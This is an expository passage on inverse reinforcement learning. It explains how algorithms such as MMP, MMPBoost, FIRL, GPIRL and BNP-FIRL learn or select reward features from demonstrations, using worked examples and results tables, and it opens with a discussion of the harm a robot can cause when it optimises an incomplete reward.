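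The general theorem, that the person's losses can be arbitrarily large, depends on several assumptions. Lowering an attribute must always free up resources, which isn't true in the example, because the squares mean that a negative value uses resources too. An omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to do serious damage. Extreme trade-offs must eventually stop being worthwhile for the person, which happens, for example, when the benefit of raising each attribute further shrinks towards zero relative to the extra resources needed. The robot must also keep optimising until its reward is as high as possible. A robot that stops early, or one whose omitted attributes can't fall very far, may still do more good than harm.

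Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person also gains if the robot leaves unchanged every attribute omitted from the reward, although this is difficult when nobody has listed those attributes. Another option is to update the reward regularly so that it includes whatever the person currently cares about most relative to the resources it requires. This works if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up.

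### Would a longer list solve the problem?

Including every feature that might matter reduces the risk of leaving one out, but it makes the weights harder to learn. Rolland and colleagues point out that a reward is easier to identify when it has fewer features. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) describe a person who moves a cup around a laptop. A robot with a sufficiently flexible reward could conclude that the person is avoiding the laptop, but also that they like to keep cups upright or simply enjoy curved paths. Ruling out the wrong explanations takes a lot of varied data.

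Chance correlations make this worse. Suppose a person makes ten choices between two paths, and an irrelevant feature is equally likely to be higher on either path each time. The chance that it is higher on the chosen path all ten times, or lower all ten times, is 1 in 512. With 20 such features, probably none will match all ten choices. With 1,000, we should expect about two that appear to explain every choice.

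A weighted sum of features can fit the choices by chance even when there are too few features for any single one to be likely to do so. Ten unrelated numerical features can almost always fit ten choices perfectly, because the learner has as many weights to adjust as choices to fit. With 16 choices, it is unlikely that any one of the 1,000 features would fit them all by chance, but a weighted sum still could.

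A long list of features also makes the test for missing features less reliable. If some combination of irrelevant features happens to fit what the person did, the estimate of β will be high and the robot will not detect that anything is missing. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues call this a fundamental difficulty with flexible rewards. They propose collecting more data from more varied situations, where a wrong explanation is less likely to keep fitting.

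## How did the first algorithms build reward features from data?

Abbeel and Ng ended their 2004 paper with two open problems: how to learn rewards that are nonlinear functions of the given features, and how to build automatic feature construction and selection into their algorithms. The problems overlap because a reward that is nonlinear in the given features can be written as a weighted sum of suitable new ones. Over the next six years, two groups developed algorithms that construct such features from demonstrations. One worked on robots that plan routes across open country, and the other tested its method on a simulated highway.

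### Maximum margin planning

A mobile robot often has one program that describes each patch of ground by features such as slope and colour, and another that finds the lowest-cost path across a map. Engineers usually wrote the rule that turned features into costs by hand, then adjusted the rule after watching the robot. In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) instead introduced a method (MMP) that learns this rule from example paths. MMP computes the cost of each patch as a weighted sum of its features.

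MMP looks for weights that make the expert's path cheaper than every other path between the same two points. The required margin grows with the difference between the paths. In the simplest version, the condition for each alternative path is

cost of expert's path ≤ cost of other path − number of squares on the other path that the expert didn't visit

A path that strays from the expert's for one square must have a total cost at least 1 higher than the expert's path, and one that strays for 20 squares must have a total cost at least 20 higher. Because real experts make mistakes, the learner may violate these conditions, but it incurs a penalty for doing so. A second penalty, on large weights, serves the same purpose as Ng and Russell's limit Rmax: it stops the learner from reaching any margin just by scaling up the weights.

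A map has far too many paths to check one by one, but the learner only needs the path that comes closest to breaking its condition, or breaks it by the most. To find it, the learner subtracts 1 from the cost of every square off the expert's path and runs an ordinary route planner on the altered map. If the planner still returns the expert's path, all the conditions hold. Otherwise the learner changes the weights:

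change in cost weights = step size × (planned path's feature totals − expert's feature totals − λ × current weights)

Features that are more common on the planned path get a lower reward, and those more common on the expert's path get a higher one. The last term penalizes large weights. Maximum entropy IRL, which appeared two years later, compares the expert's totals with an average over all paths rather than a single planned path.

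Ratliff and colleagues designed MMP to learn from examples on several maps with different starting points and goals, and unlike Abbeel and Ng, they didn't assume that the expert was maximising any reward. In one test, they made the features from a satellite image by sorting its colours into five classes and adding blurred copies to show what was nearby. From a single example path that followed a road, MMP learned to follow roads in a different part of the image, and from another single path it learned to keep to the trees.

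A second test, on laser scans of the ground taken from a helicopter, compared MMP with two simpler approaches. The first trained a classifier to predict the expert's next step. It was right 70 to 85 per cent of the time, but its paths matched the expert's poorly. In the second, a trainer marked regions of low, medium and high cost by hand. The resulting cost maps looked right, but the planner performed significantly worse with them than with MMP's maps, even though the trainer had already seen MMP's maps. This is good evidence for learning costs from whole paths, but a person had still chosen which measurements to take and how to blur them.

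### Boosting in new features

Later in 2006, Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues, in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, called the reliance on a fixed list of features arguably MMP's most restrictive assumption. They reported that choosing the features well took substantial effort in practice. Their extension, MMPBoost, uses boosting, a general technique that adds up many simple predictors, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. It repeats five steps:

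1. Fit the weights of the current features, and lower the cost of squares off the expert's path as in MMP.
2. Run the planner to find the cheapest path on this map.
3. Label the squares on the planned path +1 and those on the expert's path −1.
4. Train a classifier to predict these labels from the original features.
5. Apply the classifier to every square of every map, and add its output to the list of features.

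If the planned path cuts through woods while the expert keeps to a track, the classifier may learn to output +1 for ground that looks like woods and −1 for ground that looks like a track. Adding a positive multiple of this output to the cost raises the cost of the planned path and lowers the cost of the expert's. It also changes the cost of woods and tracks on neither path. The classifier can be a decision tree, which sorts squares by a series of yes-or-no questions, so the new feature can be a nonlinear function of the original ones.

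Ratliff and colleagues tested this on paths that people had drawn on a greyscale aerial image. The original features were the brightness of the image, five increasingly blurred copies of it, and a constant. A weighted sum of these has trouble singling out a road. If the road is mid-grey, the trees are dark and the roofs are pale, a weight on brightness gives the lowest cost to either the trees or the roofs, never the road. The best cost map MMP found was nearly uniform, so the planner drew straight lines. A decision tree can test whether the brightness is between two values, and the first feature MMPBoost built was largely a road detector. MMPBoost outperformed MMP even when MMP had additional features that engineers had designed for these images.

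They also applied MMPBoost to a large off-road robot, using 301 examples from several kilometres of driving by an experienced operator. The robot already had a cost system that the team had tuned over weeks of field testing. MMPBoost started from that system's feature maps and, after a few rounds, matched the operator's paths significantly better than the tuned system did. In one example, the tuned system planned a route through dense woods, whereas the learned costs kept the robot on a narrow path through the trees, as the operator had done. The comparison doesn't show that the hand-written features were unnecessary, because MMPBoost started with them.

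The expert can also be a program. For walking robots, the team trained MMPBoost to imitate the routes of a slow planner that works out every footstep. The learned costs then guided that same planner towards promising routes. With the settings commonly used for a two-legged robot, this sped up the search by a factor of about 11 on average compared with guidance by either straight-line distance or a hand-designed cost map, though the resulting plans had somewhat higher costs.

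*Learning to Search* (Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell, 2009) generalised these methods into a family called LEARCH, which treats the cost as an adjustable function of the original features instead of a list of weights. The ideal correction would raise the cost at every point on the planned path and lower it at every point on the expert's, but it would leave the cost unchanged on ground that neither path crosses. LEARCH therefore fits a regression function to the corrections and adds a small multiple of that function to the current cost function. The method is called functional gradient descent because it applies gradient descent to a whole function.

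Many route planners require every cost to be positive, and repeated subtraction could push a cost below zero. One version of LEARCH avoids this by correcting the logarithm of the cost. Subtracting 0.1 from the logarithm, for example, multiplies the cost by about 0.90, so the cost can approach zero but never reach it. Ratliff and colleagues applied LEARCH to walking, grasping and hundreds of kilometres of autonomous off-road driving. The learned cost may be the sum of many trees, though, which is much harder for a designer to inspect than a short list of weights.

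### How FIRL works

MMPBoost and LEARCH add to the reward without first selecting the relevant original features. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010) addressed this with FIRL (feature construction for inverse reinforcement learning). FIRL takes a large collection of simple yes-or-no features, which they call component features and which correspond to Choi and Kim's atomic features. It returns a reward and a set of composite features built from the relevant component features. The algorithm alternates between an optimisation step, which finds a reward, and a fitting step, which finds features that can express it.

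In the optimisation step, every state has its own reward, as in Ng and Russell's algorithm for finite state spaces. Of the many rewards that make the expert's behaviour optimal, FIRL chooses the one closest to what the current features can express:

minimise Σₛ (R(s) − R̂(s))²

subject to the expert's actions being optimal under R

Here R̂ is the weighted sum of the current features that comes closest to R. The unknowns are the reward and the long-run value of each state. In a state that the expert visited, the value must equal what the expert's action yields, and no other action may yield more. In any other state, the value must be at least what any action would yield, so that the expert's actions can't appear optimal just because the alternatives are undervalued. The conditions are linear and the objective is a sum of squares, so this is a quadratic program.

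The current features divide the states into groups. Each group has one feature, which equals 1 for states in the group and 0 for all others. The closest weighted sum R̂ therefore gives each state the average reward of its group. The objective measures how much rewards must differ between states in the same group. Where they differ a lot, the features are too coarse to explain the expert's behavior.

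The fitting step then builds a regression tree, which predicts R by applying yes-or-no tests to the component features. Each path from the top of the tree to a leaf combines the results of these tests into a composite feature, such as "fast, and near the police". FIRL prunes the tree to avoid unnecessary detail and uses its leaves as the features for the next optimisation step.

### One round on a small grid

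For example, a road might have four stretches, each of which a driver can take fast or slow. This makes a grid of eight squares. Stretches 2 and 3 are in a tunnel, and there is a police car on stretch 3. The driver goes slowly on stretch 3 and fast everywhere else. The component features are "fast", "police" and "tunnel".

The driver can change speed freely between stretches, so the choice on one stretch doesn't affect the options on the next. The driver's behaviour is optimal if, on every stretch, the chosen square has at least as high a reward as the other one. We require the chosen square's reward to be higher by at least 1, to rule out a reward of zero everywhere.

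The algorithm starts with a single feature that equals 1 in every square. This feature can only express a constant reward, so the optimisation step looks for the reward that varies least while keeping the required gaps. If we set the average to zero, the result is:

| | Stretch 1 | Stretch 2 (tunnel) | Stretch 3 (tunnel, police) | Stretch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
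| Slow | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

Predicting the average, zero, for all eight squares gives a total squared error of 8 × 0.25 = 2. A question about police or the tunnel doesn't reduce this error, because every stretch contains one square worth +0.5 and one worth −0.5. Asking about speed lowers the error to 1.5, because the fast squares average +0.25 and the slow ones −0.25.

The fast squares account for half of that error, 0.75. Splitting them by tunnel reduces it to 0.5, because the two tunnel squares still have opposite rewards. Splitting them by police reduces it to zero, so the tree uses that split. It also splits the slow squares by police, so the full tree has four leaves.

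But a smaller tree is enough. Merging the two slow leaves gives them an average of −0.25, which is still worse than going fast without police (+0.5) and better than going fast near them (−0.5), so the driver's choice is still the best on every stretch. This leaves three features: "slow", "fast and police" and "fast and not police". None of them uses the tunnel, although half the stretches were in it.

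With these features, the next optimisation step can meet every condition exactly, for example by assigning rewards of 0 to driving slowly, −1 to driving fast near police and +1 to driving fast elsewhere. The distance between R and R̂ is then zero, so no further features are needed. The learned reward also applies to any other road where the three component features are defined, including one with a police car outside a tunnel.

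### The highway comparison

Levine and colleagues compared FIRL with earlier algorithms on a simulated highway with two kinds of expert. Both liked to drive fast, but the "lawful" driver avoided speeding in the right lane and the "outlaw" avoided speeding near police cars. A correct reward therefore needs a composite feature in each case. Levine and colleagues published these results for the lawful driver:

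| Method | Mispredicted actions | Distance from expert's feature expectations | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.0% | 0.000 | 2.410 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 |
| MMPBoost, starting from a speed feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.410 |
| MMPBoost, starting from a lane feature | 25.6% | 0.086 | 1.503 |
| MMP | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.068 |
| MMPBoost | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.068 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.054 |
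| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.053 |

FIRL's misprediction rate was only about four percentage points lower than MMP's, but its behaviour was far closer to the expert's. The MMP car spent most of its time at speed 1, the lowest available, while the FIRL car drove nearly as fast as the expert. This difference is much clearer in the distance from the expert's feature expectations, which was 0.025 for FIRL and 0.111 for MMP. The results for the outlaw were similar, with distances of 0.027 and 0.096.

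MMPBoost builds new features but did no better than MMP, because most of the features it started with were distractors. Its first step fits weights to all of them at once, and some irrelevant features will differ by chance between the expert's path and the planned path. The classifier can also pick up these chance differences, since Levine and colleagues used decision trees of depth 5, which can have up to 32 leaves. Such a tree can separate the states on the two paths by details unrelated to the expert's preferences, such as the positions of civilian cars, and the resulting feature changes the reward wherever those details recur.

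Levine and colleagues suggest that FIRL copes better because its optimisation step covers the whole state space instead of two paths. In the small grid, for example, the tunnel question had to account for rewards in squares the driver never entered. They offer this as an intuition and leave a full theoretical comparison of the two algorithms to future work.

They tried to give MMPBoost a simple form of feature selection by starting it with one feature and letting the classifiers add others. One version started with the indicator for speed 1, because they knew that the other algorithms wrongly drove at that speed. This version matched the lawful expert's average speed to three decimal places, but it sometimes sped in the right lane. Its outlaw counterpart often sped near police cars. A good starting feature could stop the car from crawling, but the classifiers still had to learn when the expert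 slowed down, and they could use any of the distractors for this. Starting with the indicator for the middle lane worked less well, and the lawful car eventually slowed to speed 1 and stayed there.

FIRL's developers ran this comparison on a task that suits their method, because the rewards depend on combinations of features and there are many distractors. But they tried various settings for MMPBoost and gave one version a starting feature that an ordinary user might not have known to choose. The experiment is convincing evidence that constructing features isn't enough when most of the inputs are irrelevant, but it doesn't show that FIRL is better in general. In the aerial-image test, MMPBoost had only seven inputs, six of which were versions of the same picture, so it had little need for feature selection.

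### What FIRL still requires

A person still has to write the component features and set any thresholds inside them. FIRL can combine "fast" with "police", but its trees cannot test for police cars unless someone has supplied a feature for them.

The states must also be discrete, because the optimisation step solves for a separate reward and value for each one. Abbeel and Ng's grid of 128 by 128 squares would require 32,768 unknowns, two for each square. To use a continuous position or speed, someone would first have to divide it into intervals.

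FIRL also assumes that the demonstrations come from an optimal policy, so it can treat a driver's mistake as a preference. If the driver in the small grid had absent-mindedly slowed down on stretch 2, going slowly in tunnels would have explained all four choices without the police feature. If the mistake had been on stretch 4, no combination of the three component features could have explained it, because those features have the same values on stretches 1 and 4. The same researchers later dropped this assumption in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011), where the algorithm learns from experts who act partly at random.

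Finally, every state falls in exactly one leaf, so only one composite feature is active at a time. This is inefficient when preferences add up. If a driver has ten independent likes and dislikes, each tied to one yes-or-no feature, an ordinary weighted sum needs ten weights. A tree that represents the same reward exactly needs a leaf for each of the 1,024 combinations, most of which may never appear in the demonstrations.

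## How can a probabilistic model decide which features matter?

In 2011, Levine and colleagues followed FIRL with GPIRL (Gaussian process inverse reinforcement learning), which allows for mistakes by the expert. For each feature, GPIRL also learns a number that measures how much the reward depends on that feature. Two years later, Choi and Kim combined a probabilistic model with composite features like FIRL's.

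### A reward without a formula

Instead of a linear reward, which is a weighted sum of features, GPIRL uses a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. These functions map a state's features to its reward, and the model assumes that states with similar features have similar rewards. Before the learner sees any demonstrations, each state's reward has a normal distribution centred on zero. A function called the kernel gives the covariance between the rewards of any two states. If the covariance is large, a reward of 1 in one state makes a reward near 1 likely in the other, but if it is close to zero, one reward provides almost no information about the other.

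GPIRL's basic kernel for two states with feature lists x and y is

k(x, y) = β exp(−½ [λ₁(x₁ − y₁)² + λ₂(x₂ − y₂)² + …])

where β sets how far rewards typically stray from zero, and each feature has its own relevance weight λ, which can't be negative. Statisticians call this device automatic relevance determination. Cai (2026), in *Sparsity by Default*, traces it to David MacKay, who used it in a neural network that won an energy-prediction contest in 1993 against roughly 150 entrants.

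Suppose there are two features, the distance to the nearest red object and the distance to the nearest green one, and the expert cares only about red. State A is 2 squares from red and 1 from green. State B is also 2 from red, but 9 from green. State C is 5 from red and 1 from green. With β = 1 and a relevance weight of 0.5 for red, the kernel takes these values:

| Relevance weight of green | k(A, B) | k(A, C) |
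|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0000001 | 0.105 |
| 0.001 | 0.97 | 0.105 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.105 |

A and B differ only in their distance to green. In the first row, that difference makes their rewards almost unrelated. In the second, given only that A has a reward of 1, the model predicts a reward of 0.97 for B. In the last row, A and B must have the same reward, so the green distance no longer has any effect. C differs from A in its distance to red, so its reward can still be very different.

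### Fitting the actions with a simple reward

GPIRL chooses the rewards and the relevance weights together, by maximising the sum of two terms:

log P(actions | rewards) + log P(rewards, relevance weights)

The first term measures how well the rewards explain the demonstrations. It uses the maximum entropy model, so a mistake that loses the expert little reward lowers the score only slightly.

The second term measures how simple the reward is. Apart from a constant and some priors, it equals

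−½ uᵀK⁻¹u − ½ log|K|

where u is the list of rewards and K is the table of kernel values for every pair of states. The first part penalises rewards that differ where the kernel makes them similar, and the second penalises kernels that allow too many different rewards. For states A and B alone, the score works out as follows:

| Rewards of A and B | Green weight 0.5 | Green weight 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
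| 1 and 1 | −1.0 | 0.9 |
| 1 and −1 | −1.0 | −30.4 |

If equal rewards explain the expert's actions, the learner raises its score by making green nearly irrelevant. But if the actions require opposite rewards, doing so greatly lowers the score.

Levine and colleagues also subtract a sparsity penalty, the sum of log(λ + 1) over all features. Raising a weight from 0 to 1 adds 0.69 to the penalty, but raising it from 10 to 11 adds only 0.09, so the penalty pushes small weights towards zero and hardly affects large ones. It also favours using fewer features, since weights of 4 and 0 give a penalty of 1.6, whereas weights of 2 and 2 give 2.2. A penalty on absolute values would be 4 in both cases.

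In ordinary regression the outputs are data, but GPIRL has to estimate the rewards. This allows a degenerate solution in which all rewards and relevance weights shrink to zero, all states become interchangeable, and −½ log|K| grows without limit. Levine and colleagues prevent this in two ways. They assume a little noise in the features, so that two different states are never perfectly interchangeable as long as any feature is relevant. This lowers k(A, B) from 1 to 0.9975 in the last row of the kernel table. They also add a prior that penalises kernels under which one state's reward almost determines another's.

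The time needed to invert K grows with the cube of the number of states, so GPIRL learns rewards only at a smaller set of inducing points and uses the kernel to work out the rest. The inducing points are the feature lists of all the states the expert visited, plus some random ones. Using 100 inducing points instead of all 1,024 squares of a 32-by-32 grid makes the inversion about a thousand times faster. A reward with only two constant regions could, in principle, need just two well-placed points.

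The search can also stop at a local optimum. Cai warns that with this kind of relevance weight, the features that appear relevant can depend on where the search starts. Levine and colleagues reduced this risk by restarting the search from several random points.

### Objectworld

To test GPIRL, Levine and colleagues designed objectworld, a grid of 32 by 32 squares with coloured objects scattered at random. Each object has an inner and an outer colour. The agent can move in four directions or stay put, and 30 per cent of the time it moves in a random direction instead. The reward depends on two distances at once:

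- positive within 3 squares of outer colour 1 and within 2 squares of outer colour 2
- negative within 3 squares of outer colour 1 only
- zero everywhere else

All the inner colours and any other outer colours are distractors. The learner receives either the distance to the nearest object of each inner and outer colour, or a yes-or-no feature for each of these colours at each distance threshold from 1 to 32 squares. Two colours give 128 yes-or-no features. Twelve give 768, and the reward depends on only two of them.

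Levine and colleagues compared GPIRL with FIRL, maximum entropy IRL and a version of maximum entropy IRL with a Laplace prior, which penalises the absolute values of the weights and so favours rewards with few features. They scored each method by expected value difference, the amount of true reward the agent loses by following the best policy for the learned reward instead of the best policy for the true one. They measured this on the training grid and on new grids with the objects in different places. A reward based on the wrong features usually fails on a new grid even if it worked on the original.

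With 16 or more demonstrations of eight steps each, GPIRL's rewards consistently did as well as the true reward, on both the training grids and the new ones. With 32 demonstrations, they continued to do so as the number of colours rose to 12. The other methods improved with more demonstrations but still did worse than GPIRL. FIRL, which treats every action as optimal, learned an overly complicated reward to account for the expert's mistakes. FIRL also can't use raw distances. Maximum entropy IRL did worse with them than with yes-or-no features, while GPIRL did about equally well with both.

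For raw distances, GPIRL used a different kernel, which first passes each distance d through an S-shaped curve:

1 / (1 + exp(−(d − m)/ℓ))

The algorithm learns the centre m and the width ℓ. With m = 3 and ℓ = 0.2, distances of 1 and 2 map to values close to 0, and distances of 4 and 10 to values close to 1. The model can then represent a sudden change at 3 squares and little change elsewhere. GPIRL can learn this threshold, which a person would have to supply for FIRL.

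### Why a sparse linear reward failed

The Laplace prior improved maximum entropy IRL's results but did not solve the problem. Suppose the positive reward is +1 and the negative one is −1, and a designer supplies exactly the two features that matter. If the four kinds of square are equally common, the weighted sum that comes closest to the true reward, allowing for a constant, is:

| Near colour 1 | Near colour 2 | True reward | Closest weighted sum |
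|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | −0.5 |
| yes | no | −1 | −0.5 |
| no | yes | 0 | +0.5 |
| yes | yes | +1 | +0.5 |

The weight for colour 1 is zero, since being near colour 1 is bad half the time and good half the time. A sparsity prior would then discard a feature that the true reward depends on. Maximum entropy IRL would give different weights because it fits actions rather than rewards, but its reward is still a weighted sum, so the effect of one feature can't depend on another. The other thresholds don't help, because each depends on a single distance. GPIRL avoids this restriction by using a kernel that compares states on both distances at once, so squares near both colours can have their own reward.

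In the simulated highway task, the reward depends on both speed and police cars. With yes-or-no features, GPIRL was only modestly better than the other methods on the training roads. It was much better on new roads, which suggests that the other methods' rewards fitted the training roads by using the wrong features. GPIRL did about as well with demonstrations from a person as with simulated ones, even though the simulated ones came from the same model of mistakes that GPIRL assumes.

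Levine and colleagues acknowledge that they chose tasks that are hard for linear methods. They expect maximum entropy IRL to do about as well as GPIRL if a designer already has features whose weighted sum gives the true reward. In *Reward Shaping for Human Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), another group reported a similar result on its own nonlinear reward. GPIRL lost the least value of three algorithms at every grid size and number of demonstrations, and a linear algorithm lost the most.

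### Rules whose number is left open

Choi and Kim's algorithm, BNP-FIRL, again represents the reward as a weighted sum of features, but it builds these composite features itself. Each one is a conjunction, so it applies to a state only if all its conditions hold. Unlike in FIRL, several composite features can apply to the same state, and their weights are added together.

Nobody knows in advance how many composite features a reward needs, so the algorithm uses the Indian buffet process, a prior that leaves the number open. The name comes from an analogy in which customers (here, atomic features) choose from an endless row of dishes (composite features). The first atomic feature joins α composites on average. The m-th joins each existing composite with probability n/m, where n is the number of earlier atomic features already in it, and starts α/m new ones on average. For example, the third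 atomic feature has a two-thirds chance of joining a composite that contains both of the first two.

With M atomic features, the expected number of composites under the prior is α(1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/M). If α = 1, that is 4.0 for the simulated highway's 31 atomic features and only 4.7 for twice as many. The prior also gives each atomic feature a switch that can exclude it from every composite, so the algorithm selects features as well as constructing them.

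Choi and Kim score a reward using the action model from Bayesian IRL. They can't calculate the best set of composites directly, so the algorithm draws samples. It starts from a guess and repeatedly proposes small changes, such as adding an atomic feature to a composite, negating one, starting a new composite or adjusting a weight. If a new composite makes the demonstrations more probable, the algorithm keeps it. If it makes them half as probable, the algorithm keeps it half the time, which helps it avoid getting stuck. The final reward is an average over the samples, and the most probable sample provides a readable list of rules.

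This sampling is slow because the algorithm must recompute the optimal behaviour for each reward it considers. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) runs this kind of sampling in parallel for a related model by Choi and Kim that handles several experts.

### Four features instead of 21

Choi and Kim tested BNP-FIRL on their own version of objectworld, with a reward of 1 near both colours and −2 near colour 1 only. BNP-FIRL described the reward with four features, while FIRL needed 21:

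| Weight | Feature |
|---|---|
| 8.61 | colour 1 nearer than 3, and colour 2 nearer than 2 |
| −11.53 | colour 1 nearer than 3, and colour 2 not nearer than 2 |
| −7.29 | the same, and colour 3 nearer than 9 |
| 0.51 | colour 3 not nearer than 9 |

The first two features are exactly the ones in the true reward. The other two involve colour 3, a distractor, but they matter more than their place at the bottom of the list suggests. A square near only colour 1 has a learned reward of −18.8 if colour 3 is less than 9 squares away and −11.0 otherwise, although the true reward is the same in both cases. The agent still avoids such squares, but a reader might wrongly conclude that the expert cared about colour 3.

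With demonstrations from an optimal expert, BNP-FIRL did better than FIRL and about as well as GPIRL. Choi and Kim then used an expert who acted at random 20 per cent of the time, and BNP-FIRL did better than both FIRL and GPIRL. They suggest that its action model handles noise particularly well, but they did not test this explanation separately. Both BNP-FIRL and GPIRL assume that experts make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, which isn't true of an expert who sometimes picks actions at random. The result may therefore not hold for people, whose mistakes are probably less arbitrary.

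On the simulated highway, with 200 steps of optimal driving, BNP-FIRL again beat FIRL but did slightly worse than GPIRL. Both BNP-FIRL and GPIRL recovered rewards that looked very similar to the true reward.

### Taxi drivers in San Francisco

Choi and Kim also applied BNP-FIRL to GPS records of 500 trips by ten taxis in San Francisco, on a map of 20,531 road segments. The atomic features covered the type of road, the speed limit, the number of lanes, whether the road was one-way and the angle of each turn. The researchers repeatedly trained the algorithms on four-fifths of the trips and tested them on the rest:

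| Method | Turns predicted correctly | Share of route distance predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 77.1% | 32.9% |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 80.3% | 42.8% |
| Weights set by counting features | 83.8% | 43.4% |
| Bayesian IRL with atomic features | 85.0% | 46.9% |
| BNP-FIRL, most probable sample | 86.2% | 48.4% |
| BNP-FIRL, average of samples | 86.3% | 48.7% |

BNP-FIRL predicted 1.3 percentage points more turns and 1.8 points more of the distance than Bayesian IRL, which is the fairest comparison because it uses the same action model but no composite features. The difference in distance is less than twice the larger of the two standard errors, which were 0.9 and 0.7 points. Most of the improvement over the shortest path therefore came from the atomic features that Choi and Kim supplied, and the composites added a little. A simple rule that set the weights by how often drivers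 used each kind of road also did better than maximum entropy IRL. Choi and Kim did not run FIRL or GPIRL on these data, because neither was easy to adapt to trips with different destinations.

BNP-FIRL learned nine features for the taxis, six of which involve only one atomic feature. A hard left turn lowers the reward by 2.40, and not going straight lowers it by another 0.24, for a total of 2.64. A segment of one-way primary street with a speed limit of 20 to 30 mph lowers it by 0.23. According to the learned reward, a driver would therefore go straight for 11 extra segments of this kind to avoid one hard left. The drivers also seemed to prefer primary streets to highways, which Choi and Kim attribute to the short trips, 2.27 miles on average.

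One of the nine rules is harder to interpret. It applies when the road is a highway, is not a secondary street and does not have a speed limit below 20 mph, and the driver neither goes straight nor makes a soft right turn. Choi and Kim interpret it as meaning that drivers dislike turning on a highway except to take an exit ramp. Each road segment has only one type, so the condition "not a secondary street" is redundant. The sampler can keep such conditions because they don't change the predictions.

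### A flexible function or a list of rules

GPIRL's reward is harder to interpret. Its relevance weights show which features affect the reward, but not whether a feature is good or bad, or how it combines with others. The weights are also a poor guide to importance. *Projection predictive model selection for Gaussian processes* (Piironen and Vehtari, 2015) uses data generated from eight inputs that contribute equally to the output, some nearly linearly and others along strong curves. The nearly linear inputs received far lower relevance, because relevance depends on how quickly the output changes direction as well as how much it changes. A designer who deleted the features with the lowest weights could therefore remove one with a large, nearly linear effect on the reward.

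A feature can also get a low weight just because it never varied during training, as with the lava missing from Alice's maps. If the weight is zero, GPIRL treats a lava square like any other square with the same remaining features.

BNP-FIRL's rules are explicit, but they only work with yes-or-no atomic features, so someone has to choose the thresholds. Some simple preferences also need a very large number of rules. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested both algorithms on binaryworld, a grid of red and blue squares. The features are the colours of the nine squares in a state's neighbourhood, and the reward is positive if exactly four are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. BNP-FIRL did poorly because "and" and "not" can't express a count compactly. Wulfmeier and colleagues put the number of conjunctions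 at 512, one for each pattern of colours, and 252 remain even without the patterns that have zero reward.

GPIRL also struggled, but for a different reason. Its kernel, which measures how similar two states are, can be higher for a good and a bad state than for two good ones. Changing one square from red to blue can make a good state bad, while two good states can differ in eight of their nine squares. If all nine features have a relevance weight of 0.5 and β = 1, the kernel is 0.78 between the good state and the bad one but only 0.14 between the two good ones. GPIRL learned accurate rewards for some of the patterns it had seen and inaccurate rewards for patterns it hadn't.

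Binaryworld is an extreme case that its designers built to favour a more flexible kind of model, but it shows that having every relevant feature isn't enough if the model combines them in the wrong way. On objectworld, where similar distances usually do mean similar rewards, Wulfmeier and colleagues found that GPIRL learned a good reward from few demonstrations.

BNP-FIRL and GPIRL also start from a list of features that a person wrote. *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature and Policy Learning for Decision-Making* (2017) argues that BNP-FIRL is better described as feature selection than as feature learning, because it assumes the features are known. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (Jin, Damianou and colleagues, 2015) calls reliance on hand-written features a bottleneck for existing methods, including GPIRL. Both algorithms have to work out the expert's best behaviour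 across a finite set of states for every reward they try, even when the features are continuous.

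## How can features be selected when the state is continuous?

When positions and speeds are continuous, finding the best policy for a single reward can take a long run of reinforcement learning, and choosing features by trial and error requires many such runs.

### What it costs to test a list of features

A designer can choose features by trying several lists and keeping the one that best reproduces the expert's behaviour, but must fit each list's weights before scoring it. Every adjustment to the weights requires a new policy. In the experiments of Baimukashev and colleagues, fitting the weights for one list took 100 rounds, each of which trained a policy on the current reward. Six state variables, with their squares and pairwise products, give 27 candidate features, which can form about 134 million lists of any length. At 100 policies per list, testing just the 80,730 lists of five features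 would mean training about eight million policies.

In *Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions*, Bečanović, Miller and colleagues (2022) ask whether any weights could make the observed motion optimal, which takes less computation to answer. They use costs rather than rewards, and show that a linear program can answer the question if every cost in the list is convex (shaped like a bowl). The slope is zero at the lowest point of a bowl, and the slope of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the slopes, so the condition for optimality is linear in the weights.

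For example, a person rests a hand on a desk that has a lamp at (0, 0) and a cup at (4, 0). The candidate features are the squared distances from the hand to the lamp and to the cup. Whatever the weights, the point that minimizes their weighted sum is on the line between the lamp and the cup. A hand at (1, 0) is optimal if the lamp has a weight of ¾ and the cup ¼. A hand at (1, 2) isn't optimal for any weights, and the nearest point that is optimal for some weights is 2 units away.

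Bečanović and colleagues use this distance to measure how badly a list fails. A yes-or-no test would be too strict for human movement, because measurements of the hip angle during walking can be several degrees off, which could make a good list fail. The exact distance is usually too hard to compute, so they calculate upper and lower bounds. A large distance means that the designer should change the list, but it doesn't show which cost is missing. The distance can't reveal a superfluous cost either, since adding a cost never increases it.

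### Looking only at the neighbourhood of a demonstration

Maximum entropy IRL is expensive because of Z, the sum over all possible trajectories. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, avoid computing it. They assume that the demonstration lies near a local peak of the reward, and approximate the total reward around it by a quadratic function of the actions. For a quadratic function, Z has a known formula, and the log-probability of the demonstration becomes

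log P ≈ ½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log|−H| − (n/2) log 2π

Here g lists how the total reward changes with a small change in each action, H is the table of second derivatives, which describes how the reward curves, and n is the number of action values. With a single action, a slope of g and a downward curvature of h, this is

log P ≈ −g²/(2h) + ½ log h − 0.92

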